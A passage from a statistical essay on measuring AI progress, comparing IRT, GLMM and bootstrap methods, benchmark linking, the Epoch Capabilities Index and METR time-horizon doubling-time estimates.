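Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, had similar trouble with real results from 2,211 models. The standard IRT package mirt failed to converge on four of six benchmarks, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. A faster package based on variational inference was substantially less accurate than the alternatives in simulations, so they left it out of the real-data comparison. Their own algorithm ran at least 41 times as fast as the quickest competitor on every benchmark, without losing accuracy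 in the simulations. Better algorithms can solve the computing problem, but there is still too little evidence when only a few models have attempted each item.

These results are less damaging for a GLMM with fixed release effects and random item effects. It doesn't assume that abilities are normally distributed, and it estimates the overall spread of item difficulties rather than relying on an accurate difficulty for every item. With complete data, it also ranks releases by their total scores. The results are more damaging for statistical models with item discriminations, which give more weight to items that separate strong AI models from weak ones. Two releases with the same score can therefore receive different abilities. If only a dozen AI models have attempted each item, the estimates of those weights are very unreliable.

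A large number of models can also be misleading. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses results from 1,000 models on a public leaderboard, but only 869 of these are distinct, and they cover just 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper considers the duplication harmless for estimating item difficulty. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), however, warns that fine-tuned and merged copies of a few base models exaggerate precision and skew the results towards the largest families. This concern seems justified for difficulty estimates as well. If a third of the models descend from the same base model, questions that are unusually hard for that base model will look hard for AI in general.

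Models in the same family tend to have similar abilities, so an ability scale can separate developers well while providing little evidence about whether one developer's latest release improved on its last. In *OpenGameEval*, about 79% of the variation in ability was between the four model families (95% interval 71% to 87%), and the rest was between versions within a family.

Another objection is that a single number can't describe ability. Hardy and colleagues tested this on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks by comparing several structures for the underlying abilities. They measured how often each structure gave a higher predicted score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, using results left out of the fit:

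| Structure | Successes ranked above failures |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 90% |
| One general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark | 95% |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, with nothing shared | 95% |

A single general ability explains most of the pattern in scores but misses some real structure. A model with no shared ability predicts equally well, but it is worse at explaining why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. No structure that Hardy and colleagues tried fully accounted for the correlations between items. When a release improves mainly in mathematics, a GLMM with one ability spreads the gain across all subjects, and the size of the overall gain depends on how many mathematics items the test contains. Adding an effect for each combination of release and benchmark would show that the gain was uneven.

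Difficulties may not follow a normal distribution either, especially on a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks. This does not affect the gap of 0.62 between releases A and B, because estimating it required no assumption about the distribution of difficulty. But generalised accuracy is an average over the assumed distribution, so assuming the wrong shape can shift it. The error can be even larger when predicting how a stronger, untested release would score.

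### When the bootstrap and the GLMM disagree

On a large test with complete results, the bootstrap and the GLMM should give similar intervals for the average gap between two releases. In the MMLU-Pro study, the mixed model's standard error nearly matched the one from the paired formula. A bootstrap over questions would closely reproduce the paired formula's result. Mandujano Reyes shows that a mixed model and Miller's clustered standard error agree when all questions in a cluster are equally correlated and the correlation is the same in every cluster. If some reading passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, the mixed model uses one compromise correlation for all of them, while the clustered formula works directly from the data.

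Larger disagreements usually come from a missing random effect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, using 45 scientists' judgements of individual review comments. One analysis compared the factual accuracy of GPT-5.2's comments with that of the top-rated human reviewer's. A paired test on per-paper averages gave a p-value of 0.046, while a GLMM fitted to individual comments gave one below 0.001. The paper attributes the difference to the GLMM's greater statistical power.

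The GLMM may instead have overstated the evidence. It allows some papers to be harder to review than others, but it assumes that the difference between reviewers is the same on every paper. If GPT-5.2 badly misunderstood a few papers, the GLMM would count several wrong comments on one paper as independent evidence against GPT-5.2. It was also fitted with variational inference, which often understates uncertainty. The paired test avoids both problems, as would a bootstrap that resampled whole papers, so the weaker result of 0.046 is safer to rely on.

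The main assumptions behind the disagreements are these:

| Assumption in the GLMM | If the assumption is false | Does the bootstrap need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by one release on one item are independent | The interval for a gap is too narrow | No, if it redraws whole items |
| A release's advantage is the same in every family | The interval for a gap is too narrow | No, if it redraws whole families |
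| All pairs of releases are equally similar | The interval is too wide for close relatives and too narrow for unrelated releases | No, if it keeps results paired by item |
| Difficulties follow a normal curve | Estimates of generalised accuracy may be wrong | No |

An analyst can relax the first three assumptions by adding terms to the GLMM, if there are enough data to estimate those terms. The bootstrap avoids all four assumptions but depends more heavily on having enough families, and it cannot give a useful interval when a release passes or fails everything. A Bayesian GLMM can do better in such cases by using other releases' results or a sensible prior, though its accuracy then depends on that outside information being right.

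An analyst can also combine the bootstrap with the GLMM by redrawing whole families, refitting the GLMM to each redrawn dataset and taking the interval from the resulting estimates. The GLMM accounts for item difficulty, and the width of the interval reflects how much the estimates vary between redraws. METR's bootstrap already works this way, with a simpler curve in place of the GLMM. The combined method takes far more computing than a single fit.

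## How can releases be compared when the tests change?

A GLMM can include releases that were given different tests, but only if something connects the tests. Good connections are scarce because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its 2025 results on three mathematics benchmarks show the effect. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder problems, some at research level.

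| Release | Date | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 share only one test here, and it was far too hard for GPT-4 and nearly too easy for GPT-5. Measuring the gap between them therefore requires indirect comparisons through other releases and tests.

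### Linking two tests

Suppose release A took only an old test, a later release C took only a new one, and B took both:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | – |
| B | 58% | 30% |
| C | – | 50% |

B's log-odds are 0.32 on the old test and −0.85 on the new one, so the new test is harder by 1.17. C's 50% on the new test is zero in log-odds, which corresponds to 1.17 on the old test, or a score of about 76%. C is therefore ahead of A by 1.17 − 0.08 = 1.09 in log-odds, although its raw score is slightly lower.

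This calculation assumes that scores on both tests respond equally to ability. If the new test's items vary less in difficulty, its scores will rise faster as ability grows. Detecting this requires a second release, besides B, that has been run on both tests. If that release leads B by 0.4 on the old test and 0.8 on the new one, scores on the new test rise twice as fast with ability. On the old test's scale, C's lead over B is then 0.42 instead of 0.85, and its lead over A is 0.67 instead of 1.09.

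Shared items can link tests too. If the new test keeps 50 of the old items, an analyst can compare A and C on those 50, even if no release took both tests in full. But old items have had the most time to leak into training data. C might score well on them because it was trained on them, and the link would then exaggerate its lead in ability.

A link through one release is thin, because B may simply be better suited to the old test than to the new one. Suppose each release's log-odds on each test differ from what its ability implies by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. With k shared releases, the estimated difference in difficulty between the tests has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²)/√k:

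| Shared releases | Standard error of the link | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

With B as the only link, the half-width is larger than C's lead over A. Adding items of the same kind to either test wouldn't help, since B's particular strengths would affect those items too.

The shared releases also need middling scores on both tests. Two extra successes out of 200 add 0.04 to a release's log-odds if it scores 58%, but 0.70 if it scores 98%. This makes GPT-4 a poor link between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Its score of 1% on OTIS Mock AIME hardly distinguishes a test that is slightly too hard from one that is far too hard.

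With no shared items or releases, the data contain no information about the tests' relative difficulty. An analyst could add 5 to the ability of every release that took the new test and 5 to the difficulty of all its items, and every predicted score would stay the same. A GLMM with random item effects will still produce an answer, but it can mislead because the model treats all the items as draws from one distribution, and so assumes that the two tests are equally hard on average. Even when the tests share a few items or releases, this assumption pulls their estimated difficulties towards each other and makes C's lead too small. An analyst can correct this by giving each test its own average difficulty as a fixed effect.

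### When older releases have fewer results

LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, has plenty that are shared between older and newer models, but the older models were tested on only 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems.

Averaging each release's results over only the problems it attempted can mislead. Suppose an older release attempted only the 713 early problems and solved 50% of them, but would have solved 30% of the other 342. The table shows 50%, though its score on the full set would be about 44%. A newer release that solves 50% of the full set would look no better, even though it leads by more than six points on the same problems.

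Dropping the releases with incomplete results would remove the older ones, which the analyst needs to measure change over time. Comparing all releases on only the 713 common problems is fairer, but it discards about a third of the test, including the most recent problems, which newer models are least likely to have seen in training.

A GLMM can use all the results, even when older releases have none for late problems. These gaps depend on dates, not on whether the release would have solved the problem, so they don't bias the comparison once the GLMM includes the release and the item. Leaked problems still bias it, because if newer models have trained on the early problems, the GLMM's ability estimates will include some of that advantage. Only those early problems allow a direct comparison of the oldest and newest releases.

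Gaps are a worse problem when they depend on the results. A developer might test a release on ten benchmarks and publish the six most flattering scores. No regression on the published scores can recover the other four unless the analyst knows how the developer chose. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in the developer-reported scores it uses for the ECI. It also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering scores too. This reduces the bias but probably doesn't remove it, since the older benchmarks in the index come largely from developers' reports.

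### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies the same linking idea to dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

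C is the model's ability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
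|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML remains useful over a much wider range. Ho and colleagues interpret a shallow slope as a sign that a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty. This variation flattens the curve, just as it made the marginal gap between A and B smaller than the conditional gap.

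The formula leaves the scale undetermined in two ways. Adding a constant to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

These two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and every other release's interval describes its position relative to them. Any luck in the anchors' scores therefore affects the whole scale. If GPT-5's results overstated its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10%, a release that should score 170 would score about 166.

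Scores can also move when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. In a 2025 version, o1 scored about 141 and o3 about 144. In a more recent version, they scored about 143 and 147. The gap between the two hardly changed, but mixing versions would distort it: the older o1 score and the newer o3 score are about six points apart, while the newer o1 score and the older o3 score are about one point apart.

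### Intervals on an ECI score

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. To get error bars, they moved a model's ability away from its best-fitting value until the measure of misfit rose by 5%. This sensitivity check shows how tightly the data constrain a score, but the bars have no stated coverage, so they can't serve as confidence intervals.

Epoch AI has since switched to Bayesian sampling. A model's ECI is the mean of its sampled values, and its 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. If the statistical model and its priors are right, the true value has a 90% probability of lying in that interval. These intervals are narrower than 95% intervals, which matters when comparing them with METR's.

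The width depends on how noisy the benchmarks are. Epoch AI assumes that scores scatter around their expected values in a beta distribution, with the most scatter near 50% and less towards 0% and 100%. Each benchmark has its own noise level, for which the prior is centred on roughly 10 percentage points. At that level, one score on a benchmark of matching difficulty locates a release to within a standard deviation of 0.4/α ECI points. The approximate 90% intervals would be:

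| Scores available | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| 4 | ±4.1 points | ±1.6 points |
| 16 | ±2.1 points | ±0.8 points |

Epoch AI requires at least four usable scores, each between 10% and 90%. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, ±4.1 points is about three and a half months of progress in either direction. These figures are calculated as if the slopes and difficulties were known, and allowing for errors in them would widen the intervals.

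The fit also treats a model's deviations from its expected scores as unrelated across benchmarks, which seems too optimistic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If most of a Claude release's scores came from coding benchmarks, those scores would all err in the same direction, so its ECI would be too high and its interval too narrow.

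New benchmarks are also only weakly linked to older ones when few models have done well on them, because nearly all their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The method could therefore overrate the first release to do well on such a benchmark until others do well too.

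### What the index loses by using whole benchmarks

The ECI uses one score per model and benchmark, so releases A and B would enter it as 52% and 58%, without the item-by-item results that reduced the standard error of their gap to 3.1 points. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a 6-point gain on one benchmark is very weak evidence of improvement.

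Some of this extra caution is justified, because the 10 points allow for a release that happens to suit one benchmark, which comparing items within that benchmark can't reveal. But the index can't distinguish a broad gain from a gain on one family of similar items, or identify questions that a newer model may have memorised. It also takes only one score each from a competition with 15 problems and a test with 14,000 questions, although fitting the index can show that one is noisier than the other.

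Item-level methods keep this information. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, examines benchmarks prompt by prompt to find which abilities they measure. Such methods need every model's result on every question, but developers often publish only totals, so an analyst studying a long history of releases may have only whole-benchmark scores.

### METR's changing task suite

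METR links its test suites by how long tasks take humans to complete. A two-hour task is supposed to be equally difficult in any suite, so METR can estimate the difficulty of new tasks without testing the same releases on both suites. It can use releases tested on both to check the scale, because a model should get the same time horizon from each suite.

METR had a chance to make this check in January 2026, when it moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, added 73, and revised the description or human time of 53. The estimated horizons, in minutes, changed as follows:

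| Release | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie inside the old confidence intervals. This is limited reassurance, because those intervals allow for an entirely new draw of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one. METR makes the same point about the doubling time since 2023, which was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

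METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models tested with both programs had nearly the same horizons with each, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in results and that most came from the tasks and from chance. This is a good design for any change of test because the analyst can see which change affected the scores.

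The gaps in the data depend on model age here too. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some were too far from the leading edge to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. METR joined those three models' old estimates to the new ones to keep a record going back to 2019. Both versions of GPT-4 that it retested had lower horizons on the new suite. If the three older models' horizons would also have been lower, the joined record understates growth since 2019.

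Models soon approached the limit of what the new suite could measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a further extension, TH2, together with an index called MCI, which has its own modelling method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the added tasks as ones that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than the original tasks. Some of them require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring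 philosophical arguments.

Harder tasks let a suite measure improvement that a saturated one would miss, but they can weaken its link to earlier suites. Very long tasks are expensive to time, so METR may have to rely more on estimated times at the lengths where the newest releases differ. A shared error in those estimates would shift all the newest releases' time horizons together, and reruns wouldn't reveal it. A task that every current release fails doesn't help rank them, though it may separate later ones.

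### Does ability have a unit?

Even a perfect link between tests would not establish what a one-point gain means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about exponential progress or big leaps need an interval scale, where each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI ability meets this standard.

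Much of this objection is mathematically correct. With a slope of 1, the logistic formula gives an expected score of a/(a + d), where a = e^C and d = e^D. Four successive releases with C = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a = 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress looks steady on the C scale and exponential on the a scale, but both scales give identical predictions for every test, so no benchmark result could show which is right.

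Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value means nothing on its own, but describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130.

If the ECI's formula holds, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds implied by a model's expected score by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. That is enough to predict scores. Treating equal multiples of the odds as equal improvements is a choice of definition, which can't be tested with the data.

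METR's human times are a more natural unit, since people can understand a two-hour horizon without knowing about slopes or anchors. ECI scores can be converted to this unit to some extent. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Their conversion formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

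Lewis would not take this agreement as strong confirmation, because developers build models with benchmarks in mind and both measures could be distorted in the same way. How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average but no background in the particular project, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long a professional would need.

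ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much the measurement of human time affects the horizons. Including uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

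The reply to Lewis only partly succeeds. Hours are a real unit for the length of a task, but Nguyen and Fithian find that a doubling of the horizon is not the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

Another option is to place groups of people on the ability scale as reference points. An analyst can then say that a release has passed a given group without assuming that every point on the scale is worth the same. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) does this with separate scales for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. It places the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and level with skilled generalists on agentic capabilities by about summer 2026. Human experts still led on fluid intelligence. The positions of the human groups are themselves uncertain.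 Four of the ten runs of the fit reached a second solution that placed these groups slightly differently, which moved the estimated crossing dates by a few months to years.

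## How is a trend fitted through releases, and how certain is its slope?

Once releases share a scale, the rate of progress is the slope of a line through their abilities plotted against release date. Forecasts depend much more on this slope than on the position of any one release. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a time horizon of 39 minutes and the horizon doubles every 218 days. At that pace, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

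### Horizons first, then the line

METR works in two stages. It first fits a success curve to each release and reads off the time horizon, hᵣ. It then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ hᵣ = c + g × dateᵣ + uᵣ

The slope g is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/g months. The last term, uᵣ, is the release's distance from the line, and least squares finds the c and g that minimise the sum of the squared distances. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the first stage doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the horizons.

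Here are five invented releases, four months apart. Their horizons are in doublings relative to the first release, so 3.7 means 13 times as long:

| Month | Measured log₂ horizon | Height of the line | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.07 | +0.23 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.00 | −0.20 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 2.93 | +0.27 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 3.86 | −0.16 |

The slope is 0.2325 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. To get an interval, the analyst first estimates the scatter around the line. The squared distances add up to 0.211. Dividing by three (five releases minus the two quantities that define the line) and taking the square root gives a scatter of 0.27 doublings. The standard error of the slope is then

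scatter / √Σ(date − average date)² = 0.265/√160 = 0.021

Five points give only a very rough estimate of the scatter, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution with three degrees of freedom gives 3.18 instead. The resulting 95% interval is 0.166 to 0.299 for the slope and 3.3 to 6.0 months for the doubling time. Using 1.96 would have given a doubling-time interval of 3.7 to 5.2 months, which is much too narrow.

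Without the last release, the estimated doubling time is 4.0 months, with an interval from 2.6 to 8.2 months. The estimate barely changes, but four releases are too few to rule out a doubling time of eight months.

### Errors that pass into the second stage

The slope is a weighted sum of the five log horizons, with weights of −0.05, −0.025, 0, 0.025 and 0.05. Measuring the middle release's horizon at twice its true value doesn't change the slope, but the same error in the last release shortens the fitted doubling time from 4.3 to 3.5 months.

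Ordinary least squares gives every release equal weight, however precisely the first stage measured it. This matters because the newest release often has the most influence on the fit and the least precise measurement. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. A weighted regression can give each release a weight of 1/(τ² + sᵣ²), where τ is the true scatter of releases around the trend and sᵣ is the release's measurement error. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to their 2025 trend, but the newest measurements have become less precise since then.

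The second omission is the correlation between errors, which arises because an easy batch of tasks lengthens every release's horizon. The weights above sum to zero, so an error that adds the same amount to every log horizon does not change the slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their slope than in any individual horizon.

Suppose each horizon has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, roughly what a 95% interval of a factor of two either way implies. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard error they cause in the slope is 0.5 × √(1 − ρ)/√160:

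| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the slope | Interval for the doubling time from measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 3.2 to 6.4 months |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 3.5 to 5.6 months |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 3.9 to 4.8 months |

An analyst who took each release's published error bar and treated the errors as independent would therefore overstate this part of the uncertainty.

But some shared errors do affect the slope. If the long tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI, the estimated horizons of the newest releases rise the most, since older releases fail those tasks anyway. Adding 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 doublings to the five horizons, from oldest to newest, shortens the doubling time to 3.9 months but doesn't change any horizon's distance from the fitted line. The regression's standard error therefore stays the same, and the problem can't be detected in the second stage.

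The remedy is to carry the same redrawn items through both stages:

1. Redraw the item families once, with replacement, and keep every release's runs on the families drawn.
2. Refit the success curve of every release to this one redrawn set.
3. Refit the line through the new horizons and record its slope.
4. Repeat several thousand times, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the slopes, and convert them to doubling times.

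A redraw that picks easy items raises all the horizons together, and one that picks easy long tasks changes the slope of the fitted line. The spread of the slopes reflects both effects. It is better to take percentiles of the slopes before converting them to doubling times, because a slope near zero gives a very long doubling time and a negative slope gives none.

This bootstrap keeps the same releases in every redraw, so its interval shows how fast these five releases would have improved on other items of the same kind. It leaves out the scatter of releases around the trend. As a rough correction, the analyst can add the variance of the redrawn slopes to the variance from the regression. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of 0.013 and 0.021 combine to 0.024, which widens the interval to 3.2–6.5 months. This is somewhat too wide, because errors specific to one release are counted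 in both variances.

### Dates inside the mixed model

The joint method replaces both stages with a single GLMM. For a run by release r on item i, which takes a human time tᵢ,

log-odds of success = β(c + g × dateᵣ + uᵣ − log₂ tᵢ) + bᵢ

The first three terms in the brackets are the release's log horizon, taken straight from the trend equation. The item effect bᵢ covers difficulty that human time doesn't explain. Both uᵣ and bᵢ are random effects, and the software estimates the spread of each. In lme4's notation, with families and repeated runs included, this is

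`success ~ date + log2_time + (1 | release) + (1 | family) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:release)`

The coefficient on the date is βg and the coefficient on log human time is −β. Dividing β by βg gives the doubling time.

This version assumes one β for all releases, whereas METR fits a separate one to each. The assumption seems reasonable, because when Nguyen and Fithian compared the two approaches on held-out results, the shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope also implies that the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues didn't impose a shared slope and found doubling times of 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 days for the 50% horizon.

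The joint method accounts for first-stage errors automatically. A release with few informative runs has less influence on the slope, and the item effects account for items that are easy or hard for everyone. However, the method also shrinks the estimate for each release towards the line. If the true scatter is 0.25 doublings, and a release with a measurement error of 0.5 doublings appears one doubling above the trend, the GLMM would place it only 0.2 doublings above. This shrinkage is sensible for estimating the slope, but an evaluator who wants to know whether that release broke the trend also needs its separately estimated horizon.

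With few releases, standard software can also make the interval too narrow. In the five-release example, maximum likelihood divides the squared distances by five instead of three, and lme4's standard intervals use the normal multiplier. Even with perfectly measured horizons, the interval would be 3.8 to 5.0 months instead of 3.3 to 6.0. If the fit estimates the release spread as zero, as can happen in small datasets, the interval is even narrower. Bayesian sampling avoids the normal approximation, but with five releases the prior for τ noticeably affects the width.

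Moss's reanalysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a joint fit of this kind. For METR's Time Horizon 1.1 results, it gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats human times as known. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model has similar task effects, and also includes effects for families and correlated runs, but it estimates a separate ability for each AI and has no date term.

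### Why more runs don't replace releases

With METR's 228 tasks and six runs per task, the five invented releases would produce nearly 7,000 rows of data. A GLMM without the `(1 | release)` term would treat every row as evidence about the trend. If every run were independent, each release's horizon would have a standard error of roughly 0.12 doublings, and the interval for the doubling time would run from about 4.0 to 4.7 months.

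That interval is far too narrow, because the dataset contains only five release dates. Every run by the fourth release shares whatever put that release above the line, such as a good training run or an unusually long development period. The standard error of the slope is approximately

√(τ² + s²)/√Σ(date − average date)²

where s is the measurement error specific to each release. More runs can reduce s, up to a point, but they have no effect on τ. In the example, a measurement error of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 0.16 doublings specific to each release, out of a total scatter of 0.27. Even if evaluators eliminated those errors entirely, the interval would only narrow from 3.3–6.0 months to 3.5–5.6.

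Extra releases narrow the interval more. Ten releases spread evenly over the same 16 months, with the same scatter, would give an interval of about 3.7 to 5.1 months around the same slope. Ten releases four months apart would span three years and narrow the interval to between 4.0 and 4.6 months, provided the trend stayed straight throughout.

These calculations assume that each release's distance from the trend line is independent of the others. Two releases built on the same base model probably share much of that distance, so together they provide less information than two independent releases. If one developer's models are consistently ahead of the trend, including an effect for each developer can account for some of this dependence, but only when there are several developers with several releases each.

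In METR's first long record, though, most of the uncertainty in the forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon came from tasks and runs, not from the number of releases. Kwa and colleagues found this by resampling tasks, runs and models separately. Their releases covered six years, long enough for scatter around the trend line to matter little. They had much less confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, which rested on six models.

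### METR's doubling times

METR's first estimate of the doubling time was about seven months. In January 2026, METR published new estimates for both its old and new task suites:

| Published | Tasks | Releases | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (7.0 months) | 171 to 249 days |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 2019 to 2025 | 195.8 days (6.4 months) | 162 to 223 days |
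| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 2023 to 2025 | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 129 to 211 days |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 130.8 days (4.3 months) | Lower end at 107 days |

These estimates differ in more than their publication dates, so they don't by themselves show a steady acceleration. Adding later releases lowered the estimate from 212 to 196 days, and leaving out releases from before 2023 lowered it to 165. Changing the tasks lowered it to 131, and because the period stayed the same, that last drop reflects a change in how capability was measured.

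The intervals also leave out some of these differences. The March 2025 interval, for example, doesn't cover the choice of starting year, because it comes from METR's usual bootstrap, which holds the set of releases fixed.

That choice has a large effect because the releases at the start of a line have as much leverage as those at the end. The earliest releases in the long record are also hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues assigned GPT-2 a score of zero on all the longer tasks because it couldn't work with their scaffold. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, they tested the closest models still available and plotted them at the originals' release dates. The record since 2023 begins with GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes is hard to measure for a different reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. When they allowed for this,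 the horizons of some releases between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. An error in this range would change the slope of the line since 2023, and METR's bootstrap repeats the assumption that causes it in every redraw.

Shorter periods give still faster estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, cites doubling times of about four months for releases from 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 alone. It summarises these as 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. The trend may have steepened, but a single release that scored well by chance also changes the slope most when the fit covers only one year.

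Moss's estimate of 4.3 months matches METR's 130.8 days, so the joint and two-stage fits agree on the slope here. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of method but adds little evidence about the trend, because both analyses use the same tasks and largely the same runs.

### All releases or only the records?

Many capability charts show a trend line fitted only to releases that set a record when they appeared, so the line tracks what the best available AI could do at each date. A line fitted to every release tracks the average model on the market instead, and it will flatten if developers start to release more small, cheap models.

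Selecting records has a statistical cost, because a release can set a record by being better or by being lucky. Suppose a new release truly leads the current record holder by d doublings, and each measured log horizon has its own independent error with a standard deviation of σ. When the new release sets a record, its measured log horizon is too high on average by

(σ/√2) × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = d/(σ√2)

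Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| True lead, in doublings | Progress at a 4.3-month doubling time | Chance of setting a record | Typical overstatement of a record horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% | 22% |
| 0.25 | About 1 month | 64% | 15% |
| 0.5 | About 2 months | 76% | 11% |
| 1 | 4.3 months | 92% | 4% |

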